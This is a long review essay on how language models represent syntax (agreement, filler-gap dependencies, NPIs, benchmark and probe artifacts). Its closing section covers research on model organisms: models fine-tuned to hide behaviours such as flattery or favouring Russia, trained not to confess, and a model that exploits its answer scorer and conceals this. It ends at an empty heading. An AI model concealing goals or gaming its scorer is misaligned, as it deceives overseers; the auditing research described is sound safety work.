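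The NPI contexts had no such common pattern. After "No", the information reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers than in other contexts, and the most important components for if-clauses differed from those for superlatives. Jumelet and colleagues had found that LSTMs extend NPIs to contexts where none had appeared in training. The two findings may be compatible, since a model could treat the contexts as related and still need different components to recognise "if", "no" and "fastest".

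Kumon and Yanaka then ran DAS on the same filler-gap sentences. They tested both patching and DAS, first with the training vocabulary and then with entirely different words and a new sentence template. Patching scored nearly the same on both tests. DAS scored lower on the second, so the trained direction had evidently captured something specific to its training sentences. Since both the words and the template changed, we can't tell which mattered more. DAS came closer to the patching results when they applied it to single heads.

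I think the main conclusion of Boguraev and colleagues still holds, because patching also found shared mechanisms and their controls ruled out the simplest shortcuts. Their finer results are less certain. If a direction trained on "who" works poorly on "what", the model may represent the two differently, or DAS may have fitted the direction too closely to "who". Arora and colleagues ranked DAS first on the plain measure of effect, but a large effect on familiar sentences is weak evidence that the method has found what the model normally uses.

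### Types of agreement

In English, verbs agree with their subjects, determiners agree with nouns ("these books"), and reflexive pronouns agree with the words they refer to ("the girl saw herself"). Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) asked whether models use the same units for all three in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. A unit here is one of the numbers that a layer passes on to the next.

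For each of BLiMP's 67 paradigms, researchers selected the 1% of units whose activity differed most between acceptable and unacceptable sentences. The selection was fairly stable: sets chosen separately from two halves of a paradigm shared between 63% and 95% of their units. Disabling the selected units lowered accuracy by an average of 7.6 percentage points over seven models, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop ranged from 0.8 points in a DeepSeek model to 20.9 in Gemma.

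Sets for different types of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units. Agreement sets shared only 6% to 8% of their units with sets for other phenomena, and two random sets would share about 1%. No unit in any model belonged to the sets for all 67 paradigms, which is evidence against a general grammar module.

A further control makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed a sentence's meaning but kept it grammatical. Of the units that responded to these changes, 13% were also agreement units. That is only slightly less than the overlap between types of agreement, and more than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any unexpected word. The researchers also did not disable the units for one type of agreement and test the model on another, which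 would have been a more direct test for a shared mechanism.

### Agreement in a hundred languages

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* extended the behavioural tests to 101 languages. This required working out where agreement is obligatory, because a test is unfair if both versions of a sentence are acceptable. In the Turkish data, for example, 84% of plural subjects that came before the verb had a singular verb. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* therefore counted how often nouns and verbs matched in annotated text and dropped cases where agreement was clearly not required.

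The study tested 42 models. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each of three models got right, with languages grouped by how much web text exists in them. The last row gives results for a collection of much smaller models, each trained on a single language, which together cover 70 of the 101 languages.

| Model | Rarest 60% of languages | Middle 30% | Most common 10% | English | The 70 languages in common |
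| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 93.2 |
| Small single-language models | 88.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 | 93.8 |

The first column favours the small models because they don't cover all of the rare languages. On the 70 languages in common, they were still slightly ahead, and on 14 languages they were significantly better than every other model. What large models learn about agreement from English evidently doesn't make up for a shortage of text in another language. EuroLLM, trained mainly on European languages, also did worse than a Llama model of similar size on languages outside its training set.

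Two findings from the 2016 English experiments held up. Attractors made models less certain of the correct form, but the distance between subject and verb did not. However, the sample is heavily weighted towards Indo-European languages, partly because they have more annotated text and more often have this kind of agreement.

Several studies have tested whether a multilingual model uses the same components in each language. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) compared English and Spanish in Gemma 2B, using sentences with a relative clause between subject and verb. In both languages, one attention head in layer 13 passed the subject's number to the end of the sentence, and a few neurons used it to promote singular or plural verbs. The most influential neuron favoured plural forms when its value was positive and singular forms when it was negative.

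They then found the direction along which the head's output varied most in the English sentences. Adding this direction to the head's output while the model read Spanish made the model switch from singular verbs to plural ones, and subtracting it did the opposite. The model's other top predictions hardly changed. Because the researchers found the direction without using any Spanish sentences, its effect in Spanish is good evidence that the model uses a shared representation of number for the two languages. But English and Spanish are quite similar, and the researchers caution against assuming the same for more distant languages.

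Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, extended the comparison to 29 languages and five families of models. They used prompts that name a verb and ask for its present tense after a pronoun, and patched every attention head, one at a time. For each language, this gave a profile with one number for each head's importance. They then correlated the profiles of different languages within the same model.

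Profiles were much more similar between two languages whose verbs change with the subject than between one of these and a language like Swedish, whose verbs do not. English falls in between, because a verb like "speak" changes only in the third person singular, to "speaks". Its profile was closer to those of the inflecting languages in that form than in others. The similarity therefore depends on both the language and what the grammar requires at that point in the sentence.

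These prompts resemble a grammar exercise more than ordinary text. The pronoun comes just before the verb and there is no attractor, so the experiment tests how models choose an ending rather than how they find a distant subject. Gidi and colleagues also kept only items that the models completed correctly.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared agreement units across languages in a Gemma model. English shared 10% of its units with Russian but only 2% with Chinese, where "agreement" includes the choice of classifier and depends heavily on meaning. Across 1,586 pairs from 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar shared more units. Serbo-Croatian and Czech, the closest pair in this wider sample, shared 72%, while Tamil and Breton shared none. But related languages tend to have similar words as well as similar grammar, and the comparison does not separate the two.

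There is much less evidence for the other two phenomena. The studies of shared filler-gap mechanisms used only English. *Filling in the Mechanisms* notes that behavioural results are more mixed in Norwegian and Dutch, where fillers and gaps follow somewhat different rules, than in English.

### Other models, and younger ones

A head in one model has no exact counterpart in another, so researchers can only test whether some component does the same job. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found heads that carried the subject's number in layer 22 of Gemma 7B and layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, the direction found in English reversed the model's preference between Spanish verb forms after plural subjects but only weakened it after singular ones.

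Kumon and Yanaka likewise found shared filler-gap heads in every model they tested. In models with more layers, these heads were in earlier layers. Pythia 2.8B and 6.9B, which have the same number of layers but differ in width, gave similar results.

They also examined Pythia at six points in training. Questions after "know" are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in ordinary text. The scores for these questions had almost reached their final level by step 4,000 of 143,000, whereas those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Both constructions ended up using the same mechanism. This may help to reconcile the studies, because a network can depend on examples of each construction, as the retrained LSTM did, and still store what it learns in the same place.

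*MultiBLiMP 1.0* found that larger models were more accurate on agreement, but that further training to turn a model into a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 3 percentage points. A researcher who tests only the chatbot could therefore slightly underestimate what the original model had learned.

The models in most of these studies were trained on far more words than any child hears. *Filling in the Mechanisms* therefore used a model with the design of GPT-2 small, trained on about 100 million words of text chosen to resemble what a child might encounter by the age of 12. The researchers trained DAS directions on main questions and on topicalization at 19 stages of the model's training and tested each direction on both constructions. The table shows the average effect at the end of the model's training, on a log-odds scale where 0 means no effect.

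| Trained on | Tested on questions | Tested on topicalization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions | 10.6 | 6.2 |
| Topicalization | 7.8 | 9.8 |

The model had therefore developed a partly shared representation from a fairly realistic amount of text. As in the larger models, transfer was stronger when the fillers matched in animacy. But over this period the rare construction transferred better to the common one than the common one did to the rare one, contrary to what Boguraev and colleagues had found. This difference disappeared with further training.

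The models differed from children mainly in timing. Effects were weak after 10 million words, roughly what a child has heard between the ages of two and five, and became strong only after about 50 million. Children show some sensitivity to filler-gap dependencies at around 18 months. The researchers conclude that human learners need biases specific to language. I find the comparison less decisive, because the thresholds for "weak" and "strong" come from DAS scores in other models, while the evidence about children comes from their behaviour. DAS may also have overfitted, since the researchers did not test it on a separate vocabulary.

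### What carried over

| Extension | What carried over | What did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between filler-gap constructions | A representation of the filler and, in Pythia 1B, three attention heads | The proposed principles behind islands; full strength when "who" became "what" |
| Between contexts for NPIs | Some learning, in earlier LSTMs | A common set of components, in Pythia |
| Between types of agreement | 15% to 23% of the most responsive units | Most of those units |
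| From English agreement to other languages | The effect of attractors; a direction for number in Spanish | High accuracy in languages with little text |
| Between models | The same kinds of component doing the same jobs | Their positions; the size of the effect of disabling them |

Findings about agreement in one language are a reasonable guide to agreement in a similar language, and findings about one filler-gap construction are a reasonable guide to another. Both extensions stay within a single phenomenon, but researchers originally hoped they could also learn about other phenomena by studying agreement.

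### Did success on agreement predict success on NPIs?

Linzen and colleagues expected a network that succeeds on agreement to do well on other phenomena that depend on sentence structure, including NPIs. Different groups tested the LSTM of Gulordava and colleagues on both agreement and NPIs. It did well on agreement, even in nonce sentences, but it gave too much probability to "any" after a "no" inside a relative clause. Its success on agreement therefore did not extend to the part of the NPI pattern that depends on sentence structure.

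A harder agreement test would have been a better guide to the errors with "no". Marvin and Linzen's similar LSTM was close to chance on agreement when a relative clause separated subject and verb, the same structure that caused those errors. But even this prediction fails for BERT. It chose the right verb after relative clauses about as often as people did, yet a misplaced "no" still raised the probability it gave to "ever".

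Kumon and Yanaka's study adds some indirect evidence from inside a model. They multiplied the output of the three filler-gap heads in Pythia 1B by up to 1.5 and ran the model on BLiMP. Scores rose on filler-gap sentences where there was room for improvement. They also rose on agreement, but only where a phrase or clause containing a distractor came between subject and verb. Scores on NPIs and islands did not noticeably improve. These heads seem to help with long-distance structure in general, in a way that benefits agreement and filler-gap dependencies but not NPIs. But the researchers had chosen the heads for their role in filler-gap dependencies, so agreement and NPIs might still share other heads.

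On this evidence, a model's performance on agreement is a poor predictor of whether it has learned the scope of NPIs. A direct test would need many networks of similar overall quality that differ in how well they handle agreement, because better models are likely to do better on both phenomena even if the two have nothing in common.

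## Which findings came from the test and not from the model?

Some results fail to extend to new cases because they are *artifacts*, results produced by the test materials or the method regardless of what the model had learned. Researchers found artifacts in the sentences they tested, the verbs in those sentences, the text before them, the way they queried the model, and the probes they trained. In most cases, part of the original finding held after researchers corrected for the artifact.

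### Sentences that a simple rule can sort

A BLiMP template produces 1,000 pairs with much the same structure, so a rule about word order that works for one pair often works for the rest. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of BLiMP such rules can solve. It also examined Zorro, a similar benchmark of 23 paradigms with a smaller vocabulary. Zorro's designers built it for BabyBERTa, a small transformer they trained on about 5 million words of speech to children. BabyBERTa did well on Zorro, which suggested that a network could learn a good deal of grammar from what a young child hears.

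The first check used two 5-gram models trained on the same transcripts, one counting sequences of words and the other sequences of parts of speech. At least one of them beat BabyBERTa on 11 of the 23 Zorro paradigms and on about a third of BLiMP's 67. BabyBERTa still averaged 78.9% on Zorro, against 63.4% for the better 5-gram model. It had therefore learned something that the 5-gram models missed, but nearly half of the Zorro paradigms provided no evidence of it.

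For the second check, the researchers wrote one simple rule by hand for each paradigm. In Zorro's test of adjunct islands, for example, choosing the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gives the right answer every time. In another paradigm, it is enough to choose the sentence that contains "more" or "fewer". The rules averaged 94.0% on Zorro and 84.4% on BLiMP. Individual people had agreed with BLiMP's labels 88.6% of the time.

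The researchers designed these rules for the test sentences, so they show only that a system could pass without representing phrases. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues do not claim that language models use the rules, and training on ordinary text should not teach a network to rely on the third-last word. The 5-gram results are better evidence against the benchmarks, because those models learned from the same text as BabyBERTa.

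Some of the agreement results can't be explained by the test alone. In four of BLiMP's six agreement paradigms, the subject is right next to the verb, so a model that knows which pairs of words occur together can pass. In the other two, another noun comes between them. On these, a 5-gram model trained on 3.1 billion words scored far below chance and the neural models did much better, so the neural models must have learned some long-distance pattern. That pattern may be agreement with the first noun rather than with the subject, because the subject is always the first noun in these sentences. Kuncoro and colleagues had already found the same weakness in the Wikipedia test set.

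Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a more varied collection of sentences from linguistics articles and a textbook, with eight sentences for each structure. They used it to compare how much judgments vary among sentences with the same structure. On a standardised scale, human ratings varied by 0.29 and those of the neural models by 0.45 to 0.55. A simple model based on three-word sequences varied by 0.33 when they used its raw probabilities, which was closer to the human figure than any neural model. When they corrected the probabilities for sentence length and word frequency, it varied by 0.60, further from the human figure than any neural model. So even with better sentences, the result can depend on the scoring formula.

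### Models trained on a child's quantity of text

BLiMP also became a standard test in the BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition to train models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Some researchers have cited such models as evidence that children could learn syntax without innate knowledge of it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) ran no new experiments but compared published scores to see whether those scores support this claim.

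The best model in their comparison scored 81% on BLiMP after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Scores were lower on PoSH-Bench, a benchmark of the constructions that linguists usually cite when they argue for innate knowledge. A model with the GPT-2 design scored 65% after 10 million words and did little better than chance on the items about forming questions. The difference between the tests explains only part of the gap, because the models also differed. The best BLiMP scores came from a design that learns both to predict the next word and to fill in masked words. The GPT-2 design reached only 75% on BLiMP, even after 100 million words.

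Bazin and colleagues also point out that most of these models read their training text between 3 and 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. GPT-2 models scored the same on BLiMP whether they were trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children or the same amount of Wikipedia text. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that language models learn differently from children. I think a simpler explanation could be that BLiMP is too coarse to detect the difference between the two kinds of text.

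### A test that scrambled sentences could pass

The priming method that Bhattacharya and van Schijndel used on filler-gap dependencies came from earlier work on relative clauses. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) briefly trained LSTMs on 20 sentences of one type and measured how much surprisal fell on new sentences of seven types. Surprisal fell most on sentences of the same type. They concluded that the networks group sentences by their structure.

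Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated the experiment in two versions that should have failed if the test measured syntax. One replaced the LSTMs with a model that only counts sequences of up to four words. The other kept the LSTMs but put the words of each priming sentence in random order. Both passed on six of the seven sentence types.

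Kodner and Gupta suggest two causes. Some types of sentence regularly contain short word sequences that others lack, such as "that the", which occurs in "the cake that the baker baked" but not in "the baker that baked the cake". The experimenters had also chosen words that made sense together, so sentences of one type tended to use related words.

The effects in both versions were smaller than in the original study. They still passed because Prasad and van Schijndel had required only a significant effect, not one of a minimum size. Kodner and Gupta think word order and vocabulary together explain the original result. That is plausible, but they tested the two separately, so some of the LSTMs' larger effect could still come from syntax. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel's later experiment did include shuffled sentences as a control.

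### Which verbs?

A template for testing agreement usually comes with a handful of verbs. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* that the usual score therefore does not show whether a model can put any given verb in the right form, or whether the verbs it would actually produce are in the right form.

Their example is "The keys to the cabinet …" in a language with only two verbs. Suppose the model gives these probabilities (the numbers are invented):

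| Verb | Correct form | Incorrect form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| be | are: 0.6 | is: 0.1 |
| exist | exist: 0.1 | exists: 0.2 |

An experimenter who tests only "be" gives the model a perfect score. If both verbs count equally, it scores 1/2, because it prefers the wrong form of "exist". To find out how it would behave when it generates text, the experimenter divides the probability of all the correct forms by the probability of all the forms:

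(0.6 + 0.1) / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.7

Newman and colleagues computed all three scores for four transformers, using about 1,000 verbs per model. These are some of the results for the larger version of BERT, in percent:

| Position of the verb | Usual test | All verbs equal | Weighted by probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Next to the subject | 100 | 94 | 99 |
| In a clause after another verb | 89 | 67 | 92 |
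| After a prepositional phrase | 93 | 83 | 91 |
| After an object relative clause | 91 | 88 | 91 |
| BLiMP's agreement sentences | 90 | 73 | 81 |

The usual test overstated how widely the model applies the rule, by as much as 22 points in this table. On verbs that the models considered unlikely in the context, scores fell by up to 40%. The original claim survives for the verbs a model is likely to use, since text sampled from BERT would nearly always have the right form in most of these positions. (The last column measures probability and the other two count right answers, so small differences between them mean little.)

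The choice of verbs could also make a model look worse. In "The senators that the skater … are young", the usual test used "like", "hate" and "love", and BERT got one of them wrong. BERT's most probable verbs were "meets", "encounters" and "sees", all in the correct singular form.

### How common is each form?

In *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) searched the training text for the cause of such differences. They trained their own versions of BERT on Wikipedia so that they could count, and later change, how often each verb form occurred. They tested these models on nonce sentences made by combining 200 nouns and 336 verbs with 56 sentence frames.

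BERT chose the wrong form in 16.8% of the nonce sentences overall, but the error rate varied with how common each form was in the training text. It was 2.2% when the correct form was at least 16 times as common as the incorrect one, and 62.5% when the incorrect form was at least 16 times as common as the correct one. "Combat", for example, is about 100 times as common as "combats", partly because it is also a noun. Two experimenters could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same model and the same rule because they picked different verbs.

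Common verbs might differ from rare ones in other ways, so Wei and colleagues also manipulated frequency directly. They removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training text, put back a fixed number, and trained BERT again. In one series, the singular and plural forms of each verb occurred equally often, between 1 and 10,000 times each, and errors fell steadily as the forms became more common. In another, they kept the frequency of the correct form constant, and errors rose as the incorrect form became more common.

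The two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained one probe to detect whether the sentence needed a singular or plural verb, and another to detect whether a given verb form was singular or plural. With rare verbs, the second probe often failed, and the two probes' errors together accounted for most of BERT's. BERT had apparently learned the agreement rule but not that a rare form like "combats" is singular. Learning whether a form was singular or plural took between 10 and 100 examples. When the incorrect form was much more common than the correct one, the second probe still identified which form was singular, but BERT predicted the common form.

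Still, BERT did more than memorise combinations of words. It made errors in 17.6% of nonce sentences whose subject and verb had never appeared together in its training text, compared with 15.6% for combinations it had seen. A system that looked up combinations in a table would have had to guess on the unseen ones and been wrong half the time.

### The text that comes first

BLiMP and SyntaxGym present single sentences with no preceding text, although language models learn from long passages. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, put up to about 1,000 tokens of other text before each test pair and measured how much accuracy changed. They tested GPT-2 and five sizes of OPT, a family of models released by Meta.

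| Text before the test pair | Largest change in accuracy on BLiMP |
| --- | --- |
| Wikipedia sentences | No significant effect |
| Acceptable sentences from the same paradigm | Up to 20 points higher |
| Unacceptable sentences from other paradigms | Up to 20 points lower |
| Unacceptable sentences from the same paradigm | More than 70 points lower |

The last figure is for the largest model, which has 6.7 billion parameters. After several hundred words of sentences that all broke a rule in the same way, it preferred the unacceptable version of nearly every new pair. The effect was stronger in larger models than in smaller ones, and shared words and shared grammatical relations explained little of it.

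The result for Wikipedia text is reassuring because it means that ordinary surrounding text hardly affects the published scores. The large drops are harder to interpret. A model that had not learned a rule could not have kept breaking it so consistently in new sentences, so Sinha and colleagues say that the drops are not necessarily a bad result for the models. But they do show that a model's preference for grammatical sentences partly reflects a prediction about the kind of text in the prompt, and that an experimenter who includes examples in a prompt may change the preference while trying to measure it.

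### Asking instead of measuring

Researchers who can only chat with a model often ask it whether a sentence is grammatical. Dentella and colleagues did this with GPT-3 in 2023, using rare constructions, and concluded that it had "a critical lack of understanding". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, object that such a question tests both whether the model has learned the rule and whether it can report on it.

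For agreement, the direct method is the usual one of comparing the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". The indirect method is to quote those words, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the answer. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities with both methods.

Hu and Levy compared the direct method with three styles of question on six models, including three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For grammar, they used 735 pairs of sentences from BLiMP and SyntaxGym. They either asked about each sentence separately ("Is the following sentence a good sentence of English?") or showed the model both and asked which was better. The direct method was nearly always the most accurate. Showing both sentences worked better than asking about each separately. The further a question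 was from plain word prediction, the less the model's answers matched its probabilities.

They concluded that a wrong answer to such a question cannot prove that a model lacks the rule. They did not test chatbots, because OpenAI did not make their probabilities available. They also gave the models no examples of the task, and doing so might have narrowed the gap.

Katzir, a critic of language models, argued in 2023 that a model's behaviour directly reflects what it knows, because a model does not get tired or distracted as people do. Hu and Levy answer that models often correct their errors when the prompt includes examples, which would be odd if they lacked the knowledge. According to Bazin and colleagues, another group of critics, including Dentella's co-author Leivada, argued in 2024 that comparing probabilities within pairs holds people to a higher standard than models, because people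 can judge a sentence without seeing a slightly different version of it.

Leivada's objection has some force. Suppose a model gives the acceptable sentence of a short pair a log-probability of −20 and the unacceptable one −24, and gives those of a longer pair −35 and −38. It ranks both pairs correctly, but no single cut-off separates the acceptable sentences from the unacceptable ones, because the acceptable sentence at −35 is less probable than the unacceptable one at −24. A model's probabilities alone are therefore not a judgment of grammaticality.

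Measuring a model's probabilities is the better way to test whether its predictions follow a rule, while asking it questions is the better way to test whether it can judge sentences as people do. Success on the questions, such as GPT-4's almost perfect judgements of parasitic gaps, is informative about both, but failure could have more than one cause.

### Probes that learn the answer themselves

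A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it can learn things the model never learned. If it can identify the current word as "dog" from an activation, it can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun. Its accuracy would then be weak evidence that the model represents nouns.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. Their example is a probe that assigns each word one of 45 parts of speech. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45. "Dog" might get label 17, and it keeps that label in every sentence. Nothing about English could help with these labels, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. The *selectivity* of a probe is then

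accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They applied this to ELMo, a recurrent language model that was widely used before BERT. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each label. The more complex probes in the table have an extra layer of units between the activations and the labels. The network in the last row has random weights and received ELMo's vectors for individual words as input.

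| Probe | Activations | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 extra units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| 10 extra units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The first two probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 extra units can memorise random labels almost as well as it can learn real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This low selectivity shows only that the probe could have memorised parts of speech, not that it did. Reducing the extra layer to 10 units barely reduced accuracy and made the probe much more selective. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of the probe during training and was then the most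 popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably increase selectivity.

The control also showed that ELMo's second layer contains information about parts of speech beyond what single words reveal. A researcher who looked only at accuracy might miss this, because the second layer scores barely better than the untrained network. But the random labels show that memorising words is harder from the second layer, so a probe that still reaches 96.6% must be relying more on something the network computed from context.

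Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on random ones, depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions Hewitt and Liang's assumption that only the probe could learn random labels. It describes a method that gets the labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 94.3% on parts of speech and 74.5% on random labels, which made it the least selective of the probes compared, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing similar probes on the same activations.

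Another way to rule out memorising is to test a probe on words it wasn't trained on. Wei and colleagues trained their probe for verb forms on one set of verbs and tested it on another.

Researchers still use control tasks. A survey of interpretability for AI safety, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), presents them as a baseline for probes, and Arora and colleagues used the same kind of subtraction to compare interventions. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to models that reason step by step. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from the reasoning will produce a correct answer. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. In one control, the researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same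 position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

Interventions have artifacts of their own, such as DAS directions that fit their training sentences too closely.

### Who found the artifacts?

Several of these artifacts led researchers to underestimate language models' grammar rather than overestimate it. Badly chosen verbs, questions about grammar, plain probe accuracy and the small size of the 2016 language model all hid things that models had learned. A sceptic who dismissed every positive result and accepted every negative one would therefore also have been misled.

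Many of the corrections came from people who had developed the tests. Linzen, who introduced the agreement experiments, co-wrote the frequency study. Hewitt worked on both control tasks and the wider set of verbs. Hu, Levy and Gauthier helped create SyntaxGym. Hu and Levy then studied the effect of asking questions, and Levy and Gauthier studied the effect of context. The BLiMP paper reported a 5-gram model's scores alongside those of the neural models, so readers could see from the start which paradigms were easy.

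Outside critics mattered too. Kodner co-wrote both the critique of the priming study and the later critique of BLiMP and Zorro, and both relied on materials that the original researchers had shared. To challenge the priming study, Kodner and Gupta used trained LSTMs that van Schijndel supplied and ran the study's published code on its own test sentences. Their critique appeared about seven months after the original study.

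## Are models trained to misbehave easier to read than ordinary ones?

Models trained to misbehave are often easier to read than ordinary ones. Researchers usually make these models, called model organisms, by taking a finished chat model and training it a little further on examples of one behaviour. This further training leaves traces in the model's activations that ordinary chat training does not. An interpretability method can then score well by detecting those traces, much as a network could pass some grammar tests by following word order. Other ways of training produce model organisms that show the behaviour about as often but are much harder to read. None of these studies includes misalignment that arose in a developer's normal training.

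### Making an organism and auditing it

*Fine-tuning* is the further training of an existing model. To make an organism, researchers mostly fine-tune a model on one of two kinds of text. *Transcripts* are conversations in which an AI assistant shows the behaviour, and the model learns to reproduce the assistant's side. *Synthetic documents* are articles, reports and similar texts, written by another language model, that describe the behaviour as a fact.

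Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta, to show each of 14 hidden behaviours while playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The behaviours included flattering every user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they used either 3,000 transcripts that showed it plus 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which PRISM-4 had shown it.

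The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, which made them a poor test of methods for finding secrets. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore trained each model not to confess, in one of two ways. The milder way trained it to imitate evasive answers. The stricter way also marked confessions as bad answers, which made them rarer. Combining two kinds of text with two kinds of secrecy training gave four models per behaviour, or 56 in all.

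One way to test methods on a model trained to misbehave is an *auditing game*, in which players investigate the model without knowing its secret. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and others ran one in 2025 with a model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Those teams' tools included sparse autoencoders.

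That game involved a single organism, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. AuditBench replaces the people with an AI agent. The agent questions an organism, usually with one extra tool, and then makes ten guesses. It succeeds if any guess describes the hidden behaviour. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Five of the tools read or change activations. The table shows their average effect on the success rate, in percentage points.

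| Training text | Secrecy training | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 |
| Documents | Stricter | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | Stricter | −3.8 |

A tool can do harm by misleading the agent. One of the five tools pushes a model's activations towards honesty, and models steered this way often reported faults they did not have.

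With the best tool, a second language model wrote the openings of many texts, and the organism continued them. This method, which did not use the organism's internals, raised the success rate to 58.0% overall, and to 86.6% on document-trained organisms with the milder secrecy training. These organisms had learned their behaviour from documents, so asking them to continue documents was likely to bring it out.

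A researcher who tested only that group would have concluded that reading activations helps. The other three groups show how much that conclusion depends on how researchers made the organisms. Sheshadri and colleagues say they do not know which group is closest to a model that became misaligned in normal training.

### Traces on unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a likely reason why some organisms are easy to read. They examined 33 organisms built on seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters:

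- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example that a cake should bake at 450°F.
- Six had learned from bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Training of this kind can make a model misbehave on other subjects too, which researchers call emergent misalignment.
- Six played a game in which they give hints about a secret word without saying it.
- One had come to love cats after training on sequences of numbers.

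The researchers ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 samples of ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They recorded the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens, and for each position j they calculated an average difference:

δⱼ = average of (organism's activation at j − original model's activation at j)

The first few words of a random text have almost nothing to do with cakes or investments. If δ points to cakes anyway, the organism must be biased towards cakes whatever the input.

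Minder and colleagues interpreted δ by translating it into the words it makes more probable. At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. They also added δ to the organism's activations while the organism answered unrelated requests. One organism, trained on risky financial advice, responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

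They then gave these results to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. Another language model graded its answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the agent had found the broad topic, and higher grades required specific details. Some agents could also send a limited number of prompts to the organism and the original model.

| What the agent received | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
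| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent therefore learned more from the activations without asking a single question than it did from 50 prompts.

The researchers checked whether ordinary models carry similar traces by comparing three chat models with their versions from before chat training, and found little or nothing. Models that other researchers had fine-tuned to interpret medical, food or remote-sensing images fell in between, with faint traces that sometimes revealed the topic.

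This comparison is the best evidence that narrow fine-tuning makes a model unusually easy to read. It is less informative about misalignment, because chat training covers many subjects and has no single secret to find. An unwanted goal that developed during chat training might leave a different kind of trace. The researchers also lacked the developers' chat data, so they judged relevance from a general description and a public dataset.

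### Why narrow training leaves a trace

Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes all the time. They tested this by removing the lean. At each word they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

new activation = P × (original model's activation) + (I − P) × (organism's activation)

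P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖² keeps the part along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. After the change, all three models tested predicted the fine-tuning documents less well. Two predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the lean were overfitting. The third did slightly worse on ordinary text, but using comparison directions instead had a similar effect on it.

One remedy is to add ordinary text to the training data. The researchers kept their 40,000 documents about a false fact and mixed in up to 80,000 web texts. Adding only 4,000 web texts reduced the traces substantially. With 40,000, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 for any model. But the models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially Llama 3.2 1B.

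Mixing worked less well on the models trained on bad advice. It weakened the traces, but the agent could still use them to beat an agent with 50 prompts. The broad misalignment also persisted, so it was not just a by-product of training only on bad advice.

### One behaviour, seven kinds of training

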